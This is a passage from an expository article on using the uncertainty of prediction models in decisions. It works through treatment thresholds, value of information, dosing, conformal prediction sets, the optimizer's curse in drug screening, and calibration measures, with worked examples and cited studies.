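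The objection is correct when the doctor must make a yes-or-no choice now, using a probability that already accounts for the uncertainty. Many medical decisions are not like this.

### Getting the average right

A model's coefficients are estimates. Developers usually report the risk calculated from the best-fitting coefficients, but under decision theory the right figure is the average risk over all plausible coefficients, and the two can differ. Simeone warns that acting on the best-fitting values alone tends to lead to disappointing results.

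Suppose a regression puts the odds of a severe drug reaction at 1 to 99, a risk of 1%, but the true odds are equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The risk is then either about 9.2% or 0.1%, which averages to 4.6%. A doctor who avoids the drug at any risk above 3% would use it based on the regression's estimate but avoid it based on the average.

Riley and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted regression gives a risk of 0.051, so he should have one. But when they refitted the model to bootstrap samples, his average risk was 0.047 and his median risk was 0.043, both below his threshold for a biopsy.

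This example is weaker than it looks. Statisticians also use the bootstrap to detect bias. If the refitted models predict a risk 0.004 lower than the original on average, the original may be about 0.004 too low. Correcting for that would raise the man's estimated risk to 0.055, back above the threshold. The two decisions also differ little in expected harm. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, a missed cancer counts as 19 at this threshold. At a risk of 0.047, the expected harm is 0.953 with the biopsy and 0.893 without it, so the wrong decision would add 6% of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Riley and colleagues point out that such reversals are most likely when a patient is already close to the threshold.

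Averaging gives developers a reason to calculate uncertainty, but not necessarily to show it. In the drug-reaction example, the software could do the averaging itself and display only the result, 4.6%.

Doctors have more reason to see a model's uncertainty when they have information the model lacks. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk of relapse, the threshold for treatment is 20%, and the doctor remembers 20 similar patients, of whom 2 relapsed. If the model's figure comes from 3 relapses among 10 patients, pooling the evidence gives 5 out of 30, or 17%, and the doctor should not treat. If it comes from 3,000 relapses among 10,000 patients, the pooled risk is still 30% and the doctor should treat. Uncertainty can therefore matter even when the doctor has to choose between treating and not treating. Hullman and colleagues note that people often expect doctors to have information missing from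 the patient's record, and that trusting even a calibrated probability over better private information can make decisions worse.

### Buying more information

Uncertainty matters more when the doctor can learn something before choosing. Suppose treatment A has an expected benefit of +1, doing nothing has a benefit of 0, and a test would reveal A's exact effect on this patient but reduce the net benefit by 2. If A's effect is certain to be +1, the test can't change the decision, so running it would only reduce the net benefit.

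Now suppose A's effect is either +11 or −9, with equal chance. Without the test, A still averages +1 and is better than nothing. With the test, the doctor can give A only if the patient would gain 11, so the average result becomes 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 − 2, or 3.5. A recommender that displayed "+1" in both cases would not show the doctor that only the second patient should have the test.

Even if the test is right only 80% of the time, the average result is 1.5, which is better than giving A straight away. At 75%, the advantage disappears.

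Hullman and colleagues define the value of information as how much it lowers an ideal decision maker's expected loss. They also suggest treating "gather more evidence" as an available action with its own loss. By this definition, Anna's and Ben's cases differ. If Ben's doctor could find out which model was right, she would leave him untreated if his risk was 10%, for an expected loss of 0.7, and treat him if it was 90%, for an expected loss of 0.3. The average falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so finding out is worth an added loss of up to 1. Anna's doctor would gain nothing from better estimates of the same risk, although a new kind of measurement might still help.

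Even a very wide interval may not change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a prostate cancer risk of 0.005 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decline a biopsy even at 0.10, so a more precise estimate would not change his decision. A healthy 40-year-old has many more years to lose and might want a biopsy at 0.05. Part of the interval is above his threshold, so he has a reason to ask for more information.

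Riley and colleagues also suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If the split is 60% to 40%, the doctor might look for more information before deciding. The split is a helpful warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. If a patient's risk lies between 0.045 and 0.055, a threshold of 0.05 may split the distribution evenly, yet either decision would be nearly as good as the other.

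The statisticians who gave the bus example accept much of this. They think the traveller should take the downtown bus and then collect more journey times for the next trip. If a prediction model has the highest estimated net benefit but could plausibly do substantial harm, they would use it on the next patient and call for more validation data. They recommend value-of-information analysis for deciding which research to fund, and they warn that people often call for more research to avoid making a decision. Doctors can make a similar mistake by ordering tests that delay treatment and have little chance of changing it.

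### Choosing a dose

The threshold formula works because a doctor needs only one number, the probability, to make a yes-or-no choice. When the decision is about a quantity, the best choice can depend on the whole distribution.

Suppose each unit of dose above what a patient needs does nine times as much harm as each unit below it. Raising the dose slightly then adds 9 units of harm if the patient is already getting enough and prevents 1 if the patient is getting too little. Raising it reduces expected harm until the probability of "enough" reaches 10%, where 9 times that probability equals the 90% probability of "too little". The best dose is therefore the 10th percentile of the dose the patient might need.

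The results below assume that the required dose follows a bell curve with a mean of 50. Losses are given as multiples of the loss from underdosing by one unit.

| Standard deviation of required dose | Best dose | Average cost at best dose | Average cost at a dose of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.6 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| 15 | 30.8 | 26.3 | 59.8 |

A recommender that gave only its best guess would suggest 50 for both patients, which would more than double each patient's expected loss compared with the best dose. If a cautious doctor subtracted the same safety margin from every recommendation and gave 43.6 to the patient with the more uncertain dose, that patient's expected loss would be 39.6, about 50% higher than at the best dose. The doctor therefore needs to know how uncertain the recommender is about the dose each patient needs, not just about the average dose for similar patients.

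Expected utility theory supports this conclusion, because the dose with the highest expected utility is the 10th percentile. This result depends on too much being worse than too little. If they were equally bad, 50 would be the best dose whatever the standard deviation. Doctors can also start many drugs at a low dose and adjust it, which makes the first choice less important.

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, study the same difficulty in operations such as stock control, where a forecast alone doesn't show how much error to guard against. Their method adds a calibrated margin for error. It reduced costs and improved reliability in a case study of an online grocery, but it did slightly worse than trusting the forecast completely on a simpler benchmark, so protecting against error doesn't always improve the average result.

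Binding affinity poses a similar problem in drug discovery. Suppose a model predicts that two compounds each bind an unintended protein with a pKd of 5, and that a pKd above 6 would be dangerous. If the prediction's standard deviation is 0.4 for the first compound and 1 for the second, the chance of dangerous binding is 0.6% for the first and 16% for the second. If a laboratory test costs one-twentieth as much as missing the problem, the test is worth running when that chance is above 5%. The laboratory should therefore test only the second compound, although both have the same predicted pKd.

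### Avoiding the worst case

Some people would accept a worse average result to reduce the chance of a very bad one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a person needs from a model. The paper judges each action by its value at risk, the utility it will reach or exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

They prove that the best policy by this standard can always work as follows. The model produces a prediction set of possible diagnoses for the chosen probability, and the doctor picks the action whose worst result within that set is best. On this view, a cautious doctor who has a well-designed set doesn't also need the probabilities.

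Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, using these utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst results are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for additional testing, so testing is the best choice under the rule.

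The policy that maximised expected utility had the best average result, but it took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious policy, using sets designed to contain the true condition 98% of the time, took no action in fewer than 10% of them. Its average utility was less than 5% lower, a loss many doctors would gladly accept to leave fewer of these cases without action.

An expected-utility theorist would look at the utility table first. Suppose a patient is either normal or has COVID-19. Compared with testing, taking no action gains 6 units of utility if the patient is normal and loses 8 if the patient has COVID-19, so testing is better only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 6/14, or 43%. In this table, a missed case is only slightly worse than an unnecessary test, and the policy acted accordingly. If missing COVID-19 is a critical mistake, its utility should be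 much lower.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) made a change of this kind, multiplying the penalty for serious mismatches by ten. In the same two-condition case, this lowers the threshold for testing from 43% to about 6%. With these penalties, the 2025 policy's average loss rose sharply as the researchers allowed the sets to miss the true condition more often, because the policy ignores everything outside the set. Their own rule also takes the worst loss in the set, but if a condition outside the set could produce a greater loss, the rule adds the difference multiplied by the permitted error rate.

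Suppose the set contains only "normal" and may be wrong 10% of the time. The 2025 rule takes no action. Under the new losses, taking no action loses 0 if the true state is in the set and up to 100 if it is not, so the loss could average as much as 10. Testing has a loss of 6, so Wang and Dobriban's rule selects testing. In their experiments, the rule almost eliminated critical mistakes when these carried large losses, and its average loss was close to that of the policy that maximised expected utility.

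A more basic weakness of value at risk is that it limits how often bad results occur but not how bad they are, as Simeone explains. Suppose one drug cures 96% of patients and kills the other 4%, while another reliably gives a partial recovery. At the 95% level, value at risk does not count the deaths and favours the first drug, because it gives a full cure at least 95% of the time. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) instead uses the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, which would count the deaths if applied to the worst 5%.

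The guarantee in the 2025 work is also an average over all patients. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy can look safe overall while one of its actions, such as surgery, goes wrong too often. Their version requires the guarantee to hold for each action separately. On the X-ray task, neither the 2025 method nor the policy that maximised expected utility ever chose quarantine, while the new method chose it for 2.72% of patients.

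Zhu and colleagues also report that the 2025 method's sets contained an average of 3.25 of the four conditions. With the utilities in the table, any set of two or more conditions leads to additional testing, so an average of 3.25 means at least three-quarters of patients would be sent for more tests. The cautious policy seems to be safe in this experiment largely because testing is a fairly safe and cheap alternative, which many treatment decisions lack.

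Choosing a treatment is also harder than making a diagnosis because the treatment changes the outcome, whereas the diagnosis doesn't depend on what is done next. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case approach to treatment choices. It calibrates its prediction sets on past cases where the recorded action matches the one the policy would take, and gives more weight to cases where that action was unlikely for the patient. A new policy that often disagrees with past doctors will have few matching cases for calibration.

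An expected-utility theorist can reject the worst-case approach. If a patient dreads a particular outcome, its utility should be lower, and maximising expected utility will then avoid it to the right degree. Adding a separate aversion to bad outcomes counts the same fear twice. If the utilities are right, a hospital that follows the cautious policy also does less good in total. The best reply is that hospitals may not trust a model's probabilities for individual patients, and a prediction set with reliable coverage requires less of the model. However, the worst-case rule still requires someone to state the utilities. Aversion to the worst case is therefore a weaker reason to report uncertainty than the unequal harms of dosing errors or the chance to run a test, both of which an expected-utility theorist would accept.

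### Which choices are forced

When doctors must choose a treatment before they can learn more, they can usually revisit the choice soon. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must start an antibiotic before the laboratory can identify the bacterium. The doctor should choose the drug with the best expected result. An interval around each estimate would add little if the software has already averaged properly over the uncertainty and the doctor has no other evidence. The laboratory results arrive a day or two later, and the doctor can then change the drug. A surgeon who must decide at once whether to operate on a head injury is in a similar position, but can't undo an operation.

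When a decision can be delayed or revised, knowing the uncertainty helps determine whether to test first and how soon to check the result. A man considering a prostate biopsy can usually repeat a blood test or have a scan first. Someone near the threshold for a statin can wait a few months and measure their cholesterol again. A psychiatrist choosing an antipsychotic may have to prescribe one today, but can review it in a few weeks and switch. Uncertainty matters most before treatments with permanent effects, such as removing an organ, because the doctor can't correct a mistake later.

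Laboratories have even more freedom, since running an assay is itself a way to get information. A team with money for 100 assays can test 100 compounds in batches and use the early results to choose the later compounds. A decision to give a compound to people for the first time is much harder to reverse, and the team can nearly always run another off-target test beforehand.

A recommender that only ranks drugs can make it seem that a doctor must choose one of them now. If the list ranks drug X above drug Y but leaves out "repeat the scan" and "ask a specialist", a doctor who works from it compares only the drugs. When X scores just 0.01 higher than Y and a cheap test could show which is better for this patient, the best option may be to run the test, which isn't on the list.

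## Why the top of a ranked list misleads in drug-target screening

A laboratory can't assay every compound, so it might use a model to score 10,000 of them against one protein and then buy the ten with the highest scores. Those ten scores will usually be too high, even if the model's errors average zero across all 10,000.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose three compounds bind a protein equally well, and a model's score for each is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the compound with the highest error ranks first, and its score is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten equally good compounds, the top score is too high by 1.54 on average, and with 10,000, by about 3.85.

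Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its average size for up to ten options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that top scores are never too low on average if each score is right on average. The top-scoring option scores at least as high as the truly best option but is truly no better, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, so the top-scoring option's error must average zero or more.

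The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values are equally spaced. If the gaps equal the standard deviation of the errors, the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the top score is too high by 0.54 on average. If the gaps are three times as large, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

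Errors shared by all the scores distort the top of a ranked list less than independent errors do. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, because this happens whenever at least one of the two is too high. If the errors always match, it is too high 50% of the time, and picking the higher estimate adds no bias. In a drug screen, the errors are partly shared. A model that overrates one chemical family will rank many of its compounds too high, so a shortlist of ten closely related compounds may fail for a single reason.

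The effect can be very large in a screen. Suppose the true pKd values in a library of 10,000 compounds follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-ranked compound will have a predicted pKd of about 9.3 but a true pKd of about 5.9, so it binds nearly 3,000 times less tightly than predicted. The best compound in the library has a true pKd of about 6.9 and is probably further down the list.

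### When the order is wrong

A high score can be corrected by moving it towards the library's average. For this library, the expected true value is

5 + (score − 5) × 0.5² / (0.5² + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the model's error for that compound. If s is 1, the fraction is 0.2, so only a fifth of a compound's lead over the average is likely to be real.

The correction can change the order of the compounds only if s varies between them, so that some scores are less reliable than others. If s is the same for every compound, the laboratory should expect less from its shortlist and may decide that the screen isn't worth running, but the compound with the highest score is still the best one to buy.

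| Compound | Score | Standard deviation of error | Share of lead that is real | Expected true pKd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 7.0 |

A ranked list puts A above B, but B's expected pKd is 1.4 units higher, which means binding about 25 times tighter.

Compounds like A also tend to push compounds like B out of the top of the list. Suppose half of the 10,000 predictions are as uncertain as A's and half are as uncertain as B's. About 18 compounds in the more uncertain half will score above 8, and almost certainly none in the other half will, so the whole top ten will come from the more uncertain half. The best-scoring compound in the other half will score only about 7.1, but its true pKd will average about 6.6, compared with 5.8 for the compound at the top of the list.

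The correction depends on an accurate value of s. If the model reported an error of 0.25 for compound A when the true error was 1, A's corrected value would be 7.4, and A would again rank above B. Such underestimates are most likely for unfamiliar compounds, since Khalil and colleagues found that evidential networks were overconfident on new chemistry.

The expected values also depend on what the laboratory assumes about the library. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. A laboratory can estimate them from earlier screens, but a bell curve may poorly describe a library in which most compounds hardly bind and a few bind strongly. Suppose one compound in 1,000 belongs to a separate group of strong binders, with an average pKd of 8 and the same spread of 0.5. A then has about a 4% chance of belonging to that group, and B has a 94% chance. Their expected values become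 5.7 and 7.6, so B is still the better purchase.

### Scores that need no correction

The software could make this correction itself and display 5.6 for A and 7.0 for B. Smith and Winkler recommend essentially this, and they show that someone who chooses the highest corrected value should not expect to be disappointed on average, provided the assumptions behind the correction are right. The laboratory could then work down a list of single numbers without seeing any intervals, just as a doctor could use the averaged drug-reaction risk.

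Some models may not need the extra step. The example assumed that a score is the true value plus an independent error. But developers often train models to minimise squared error, which is lowest when each prediction equals the average measured value among compounds with the same input features. If training succeeds, compounds with a score of 8 have an average pKd of 8, and the optimizer's curse disappears. Gaussian processes make this adjustment automatically.

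A laboratory can check whether a model's scores are averages of this kind by measuring the pKd of some compounds that the model scored near 8. If the measured values average 6, the scores need correcting. The check has to include compounds that differ from the training data as much as those in the planned screen do, because scores can be right on average for compounds similar to the training data and far too high for others.

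There is some evidence that current models haven't fully solved this problem. In *TerraBind*, Rossi, Pederson and colleagues (2026) describe a binding model from Terray Therapeutics that also estimates its uncertainty. They acknowledge that the model's predicted distributions "tend to be optimistic" and give too little probability to weak binding. They add that in some domains, models can have high false-positive rates that the predicted probabilities don't reflect.

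### Cautious, greedy and exploratory rules

The compound with the highest prediction may not be the best one to test, even if every prediction is a proper average. Luo and colleagues describe three ways to use a prediction and its uncertainty.

A greedy rule ranks compounds by predicted affinity alone. A cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation, which favours compounds with low uncertainty. An exploratory rule adds that multiple instead, to favour compounds that might bind very strongly. The following invented example uses a multiple of 1 and assumes the predictions need no further correction.

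| Compound | Predicted pKd | Standard deviation | Cautious score | Exploratory score | Chance pKd is above 6.5 | Chance pKd is above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 99% | Almost 0% |
| L | 7.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 88% | 9% |
| M | 6.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 53% | 18% |

The greedy rule picks L, the cautious rule picks K and the exploratory rule picks M. If a laboratory has one attempt and any pKd above 6.5 will do, it should test K. If it needs a pKd above 8, it should test M, even though M's predicted pKd is the lowest and least certain. Testing M may also improve the model's predictions for related compounds more than testing K or L would, which is useful if the laboratory plans further rounds.

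Uncertain compounds should therefore not always rank lower. When good hits are rare, a laboratory may find them only among compounds with uncertain predictions. The output should still include uncertainty, because the laboratory cannot tell from the predicted values alone that K is the safest choice and M the most promising. Alternatively, the laboratory could specify that it needs a pKd above 8, and the software could rank compounds by their chance of exceeding it.

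The standard deviation in an exploratory rule should measure only uncertainty about a compound's true pKd. If it also includes assay noise, the rule will favour compounds with noisy measurements, even when another test would reveal little about how well they bind.

A cautious rule can also roughly correct for the optimizer's curse. Subtracting one standard deviation from the scores of A and B gives 7.0 and 7.25, which correctly ranks B first, although 7.0 is still far above A's expected value of 5.6. Subtracting only half a standard deviation gives 7.5 and about 7.4, which wrongly ranks A first. If the predictions are already proper averages, a cautious rule penalises uncertain compounds a second time. That makes sense for a laboratory that wants to avoid failures, but it lowers the average affinity of the selected compounds.

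### Replaying old screens

Researchers can compare selection rules by hiding the results of a completed screen and having a model select which of them to reveal. Because the measurements already exist, they can test several rules on the same compounds without running new experiments.

Luo and colleagues used this approach to test KDBNet, an ensemble of neural networks that predicts binding from the three-dimensional structures of a kinase and a drug. They tested it on two public collections of kinase measurements, Davis and KIBA, using pairs in which the drug, the protein, or both were absent from the training data. KDBNet was more accurate than earlier models in every test.

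Its uncertainty estimates were also informative. For the Davis predictions, the average error fell steadily as the uncertainty fell, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. But this correlation describes averages over many predictions, which smooth out most of the variation between individual pairs, so a particular confident prediction could still be badly wrong.

The researchers then used KDBNet to select its training data. They trained it on a random 1% of the KIBA training data and added more in rounds, using one of three rules: highest uncertainty, highest predicted affinity, or random choice. When they added the most uncertain pairs, KDBNet became about as accurate with half the data as with all of it, and its accuracy improved faster than under the other two rules.

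The model was the same each time, so the difference in accuracy must come from the selection rule. This is good evidence that knowing the uncertainty helps a laboratory decide what to measure when it wants to improve a model, but it doesn't show that the laboratory would also find more strong binders.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues started with about 100 pairs from the Davis data and used KDBNet with an exploratory rule to search a pool of 10,000 for the 500 that bound most strongly. After 1,000 pairs had been revealed, KDBNet had found half of the 500, while a random search would find about 50 on average. It also outperformed models based on Gaussian processes. But the comparison did not include KDBNet with a greedy rule, so it is unclear how much of the success came from exploring and how much from KDBNet's more accurate predictions.

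The same problem affects the test of a cautious rule, in which each model picked its ten best drug-protein pairs. KDBNet's picks had stronger average binding than those of the other models, some of which gave no uncertainty estimates. The dissociation constant, or Kd, is the concentration at which a compound occupies half of the protein, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. KDBNet's picks had an average Kd below 0.5 micromolar when either the drug or the protein was new, and 3.5 micromolar when both were. The study that produced the data counted any Kd below 3 micromolar as very strong binding.

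The average of 3.5 isn't enough to tell how many of the ten picks were good. Values in this dataset go up to 10 micromolar, so six or seven excellent pairs and three or four failures could have the same average as ten mediocre pairs. A laboratory looking for a single starting compound would much prefer the mix of excellent pairs and failures.

Rossi and colleagues came closer to separating the model from the selection rule. They simulated a drug project using more than 2,500 molecules that Terray had already tested against one protein. In each cycle, a model chose five molecules and then saw their measured affinities. The researchers compared four approaches:

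- Boltz-2, another binding model, with a greedy rule
- TerraBind with a greedy rule
- TerraBind with a greedy rule, updating its predictions after each cycle
- TerraBind with the same updating, but choosing each batch to maximise the expected affinity of its best member

The two approaches without updating did similarly badly. By the last cycle, the best molecule found by the fourth approach was six times as potent as the best found without updating. Part of this gain came from learning between cycles, because updating with a greedy rule also did much better than not updating. Choosing the batch as a whole improved the result further. Both updating approaches used the same model and updated it in the same way, so this extra improvement can be attributed to the selection rule.

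The batch rule works by spreading the risk. Suppose a laboratory can test two of three compounds. Two are close relatives that each have a 50% chance of binding, and either both bind or neither does. The third is unrelated and has a 40% chance. A greedy rule picks the two relatives and has a 50% chance of finding a binder. Picking one relative and the unrelated compound raises the chance to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. The laboratory can't calculate this from an interval around each prediction alone, because it also needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong together.

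Updating the predictions also depended on uncertainty. TerraBind uses a small additional network to generate many plausible predictions for all the molecules at once, and these show how a result for one molecule should change the predictions for others. A laboratory could instead retrain an ordinary model after each cycle, which would take longer but might capture some of the same benefit. The experiment covered only one protein, and in many cases a slight change to a molecule greatly changed its affinity, so it is unclear whether the gain would be as large for an easier target.

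*Evidential deep learning-based drug-target interaction prediction* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares ranking by probability with ranking by uncertainty. Its model, EviDTI, predicts whether a drug and a protein interact by outputting two numbers that work like amounts of evidence for and against an interaction. The probability of an interaction is the first number divided by the sum of both, and the uncertainty is 2 divided by that sum. If the numbers are 9 and 1, the probability is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.2. If they are 90 and 10, the probability is still 0.9 but the uncertainty is 0.02.

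In tests on three public datasets, the 5% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty were more than 90% accurate, while the 5% with the highest were only 50% to 60% accurate. Another test used drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2022, none of which were in the training data. It mixed 24 real drug-target pairs with 24 random pairs that were assumed not to interact. When the pairs were ranked by uncertainty, the top three were all real, as were more than 80% of the top ten. When they were ranked by probability, only the top pair was real every time.

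EviDTI was about as accurate on the public datasets as the same network without its uncertainty layer, so the better shortlist probably did not come from better predictions overall. But the test was small and unusually easy, because half of the 48 pairs were real interactions and even a random shortlist would have been right half the time. An actual screen may contain only a few binders among thousands of compounds. Zhao and colleagues describe EviDTI's general performance on outside data as "not impressive".

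Ranking by uncertainty alone could also badly mislead. If the evidence is 50 for an interaction and 50 against it, the uncertainty is again only 0.02, but the probability that the pair interacts is 50%. A laboratory would need to consider both the probability and the uncertainty.

### Testing the selected compounds

Old data can show how a rule would have performed on compounds that somebody had already chosen to measure. To find out whether a model works on untested compounds, researchers have to buy them and run assays. Three teams did so, but their experiments were a better test of whether the models are useful than of how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

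Hie, Bryson and Berger (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Machine Learning Accelerates Biological Discovery and Design*, trained a Gaussian process on 72 compounds that other researchers had measured against more than 400 kinases. They then used it to search a library of 10,833 compounds. Many of these were very different from the 72, and unreliable scores are most likely to crowd the top of a list when compounds differ this much from the training data.

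The team searched for compounds that would bind three human kinases and PknB, a kinase that the tuberculosis bacterium needs to survive. According to MIT News' *Machine learning uncovers potential new TB drugs*, about 90% of the molecules to which the model assigned the highest certainty were true hits. Some of the compounds selected for PknB also inhibited the growth of tuberculosis bacteria in culture medium and inside human immune cells.

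The researchers also trained a conventional model without uncertainty on the same 72 compounds and used it to screen the same library. Hie said that this model "just gets horribly confused" and proposed very odd chemical structures. The optimizer's curse would produce this result if the model's scores for unfamiliar molecules were wildly inaccurate. But MIT News gives no hit rate for the conventional model, and instead compares the 90% with the 30% to 40% typical of existing models used in drug screens. Those models may have been tested on harder proteins or different libraries.

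Better point estimates may also explain part of the difference between the two models. A Gaussian process pulls its predictions for unfamiliar compounds towards the average, so many of the strange molecules might have dropped down its list even if it had ranked compounds by predicted value alone. Comparing the Gaussian process's shortlists with and without the uncertainty term would separate the two effects.

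Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of laboratory tests in *Leveraging multiple data types for improved compound-kinase bioactivity prediction*. They trained a model on precise measurements of compounds' activity against kinases and on cheaper measurements taken at only a few doses. They then used it to select 297 untested pairs, covering 13 kinases, that it predicted would be active at a concentration of 1,000 nanomolar or less. Laboratory tests showed that 40% of these were hits. The hit rate was 33% among 142 pairs with compounds absent from the training data.

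The team also tested 50 pairs that the model predicted would be inactive, and 39 of them (78%) were. The other 11 were more active than the team's definition of inactive allowed. A chemist who relied on the predictions alone to rule out off-target effects in a safety check would have dismissed all 11.

The researchers selected these 347 pairs without using uncertainty, although their model can be treated as a Gaussian process and so gives an uncertainty for each pair. They later calculated that keeping only pairs with an uncertainty of 0.6 or less, and raising the minimum predicted activity from 6 to 6.5, would have increased the hit rate from 40% to 50%, and from 33% to 43% for new compounds. Because they changed both criteria together, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from using uncertainty.

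The higher activity cutoff could explain much of the improvement. For most of the pairs, a hit meant at least 75% inhibition at 1,000 nanomolar. Under the standard dose-response formula, a compound with a predicted activity of 6 would reach only 50% at that dose, and would need an activity of about 6.5 to reach 75%. The first cutoff was therefore too low for the team's definition of a hit, and raising it to 6.5 should have improved the hit rate even without using uncertainty. The researchers also knew the results when they made the calculation, and cutoffs that look good on one set of results often do less well on the next.

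The uncertainty estimates were informative, since kinases with higher uncertainty tended to have lower hit rates. The model was less certain about ACVR1, which had only about 200 measurements in the training data, than about the well-studied kinase EGFR, which had about 6,000. A chemist could get part of this information by counting the measurements for each kinase, but the uncertainty estimate also depends on whether a particular compound resembles those already tested.

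Zhao and colleagues used EviDTI to predict interactions between 51 possible kinase drugs and 67 kinases, then used uncertainty to choose compounds for the laboratory. They tested the seven predictions with the lowest uncertainty for each of two cancer-related kinases, FAK and FLT3. They report that three compounds inhibited FAK, all at concentrations below 100 nanomolar. Two compounds increased FLT3's activity, which could be the opposite of what a cancer drug should do. EviDTI predicts whether a drug and a protein interact, not what the drug does to the protein, so even accurate uncertainty estimates would not have revealed this risk.

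All 51 compounds came from a collection of kinase drugs and similar molecules, so some would probably have worked whichever rule the team used to choose them. The researchers did not test a second group chosen by probability alone. Another of their checks shows why a comparison matters. EviDTI correctly classified 16 of 22 drug-target pairs from a patent, but 20 of those pairs were known to interact, so predicting that every pair interacts would have got 20 right.

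A laboratory could settle the question by using one model to make two shortlists, one with its uncertainty estimates and one without, and testing both. If using the estimates raises the hit rate from 40% to 50%, each list would need about 390 pairs for a good chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 780, is more than twice the number of pairs Theisen and colleagues tested. But if the true difference is close to the one MIT News describes, 35% versus 90%, about 15 compounds on each list should be enough.

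## When a stated uncertainty can be believed

Uncertainty estimates can be wrong, just as predictions can. In the last section's example, compound A would have returned to the top of the list if the model had understated its error. A laboratory or hospital therefore has to check stated uncertainties against many real results, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a 70% chance was right.

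### Checking probabilities

Suppose a recommender states the probability that a drug will work for each of 100 patients, and all of them then take it.

| Stated probability | Patients | Patients who responded | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram plots the actual rate against the stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the first point lies well below the diagonal and the last lies above it. The recommender is overconfident at both ends because it overestimates the chance of success in the first group and underestimates it in the last.

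The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight. In this case it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.11.

Real models give many different probabilities, so researchers sort predictions into bins before comparing them with outcomes. In a small bin, the predicted and actual rates can differ widely by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten patients a 50% chance of responding, their actual response rate will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. For this reason, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*, put equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

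A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, as the earlier biopsy example showed. Here 55 of the 100 patients responded, so a model that gave everyone a 55% chance would have an ECE of 0.

The Brier score accounts for usefulness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of a response and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a response and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. If the stated probability is 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a patient who responds and 0.81 for one who doesn't.

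| Model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender | 0.11 | 0.238 |
| 55% for everyone | 0 | 0.248 |
| The actual rate for each group | 0 | 0.219 |

The recommender has a better Brier score than the useless model, despite its worse ECE. But Brier scores also depend on how common the outcome is, so a score means little without the score of a model that gives everyone the average probability. If only 5% of patients responded, giving everyone a 5% chance would score 0.048, which looks excellent.

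### Checking intervals

For numerical predictions such as binding affinity, the simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model is calibrated, about 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true value.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach any coverage if its intervals are wide enough. An interval from pKd 2 to pKd 12 would contain the true value for nearly every compound and be useless to a chemist. The interval score, for which lower is again better, discourages wide intervals by adding a penalty for each miss to the interval's width. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 6 to 8 scores 2 if it contains the measured value, but 4 if the measured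 value is 8.1.

There are many other measures of calibration for numerical predictions. When Wibbeke and colleagues compared them on 26 datasets, the measures often gave conflicting results, sometimes even about whether an adjustment had improved a model. They warn that this lets researchers pick whichever measure makes their method look best.

Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage for some cases. If a fifth of compounds are unfamiliar to a model, its intervals might contain the true value for all of the familiar compounds but only 75% of the unfamiliar ones, and overall coverage would still be 95%.

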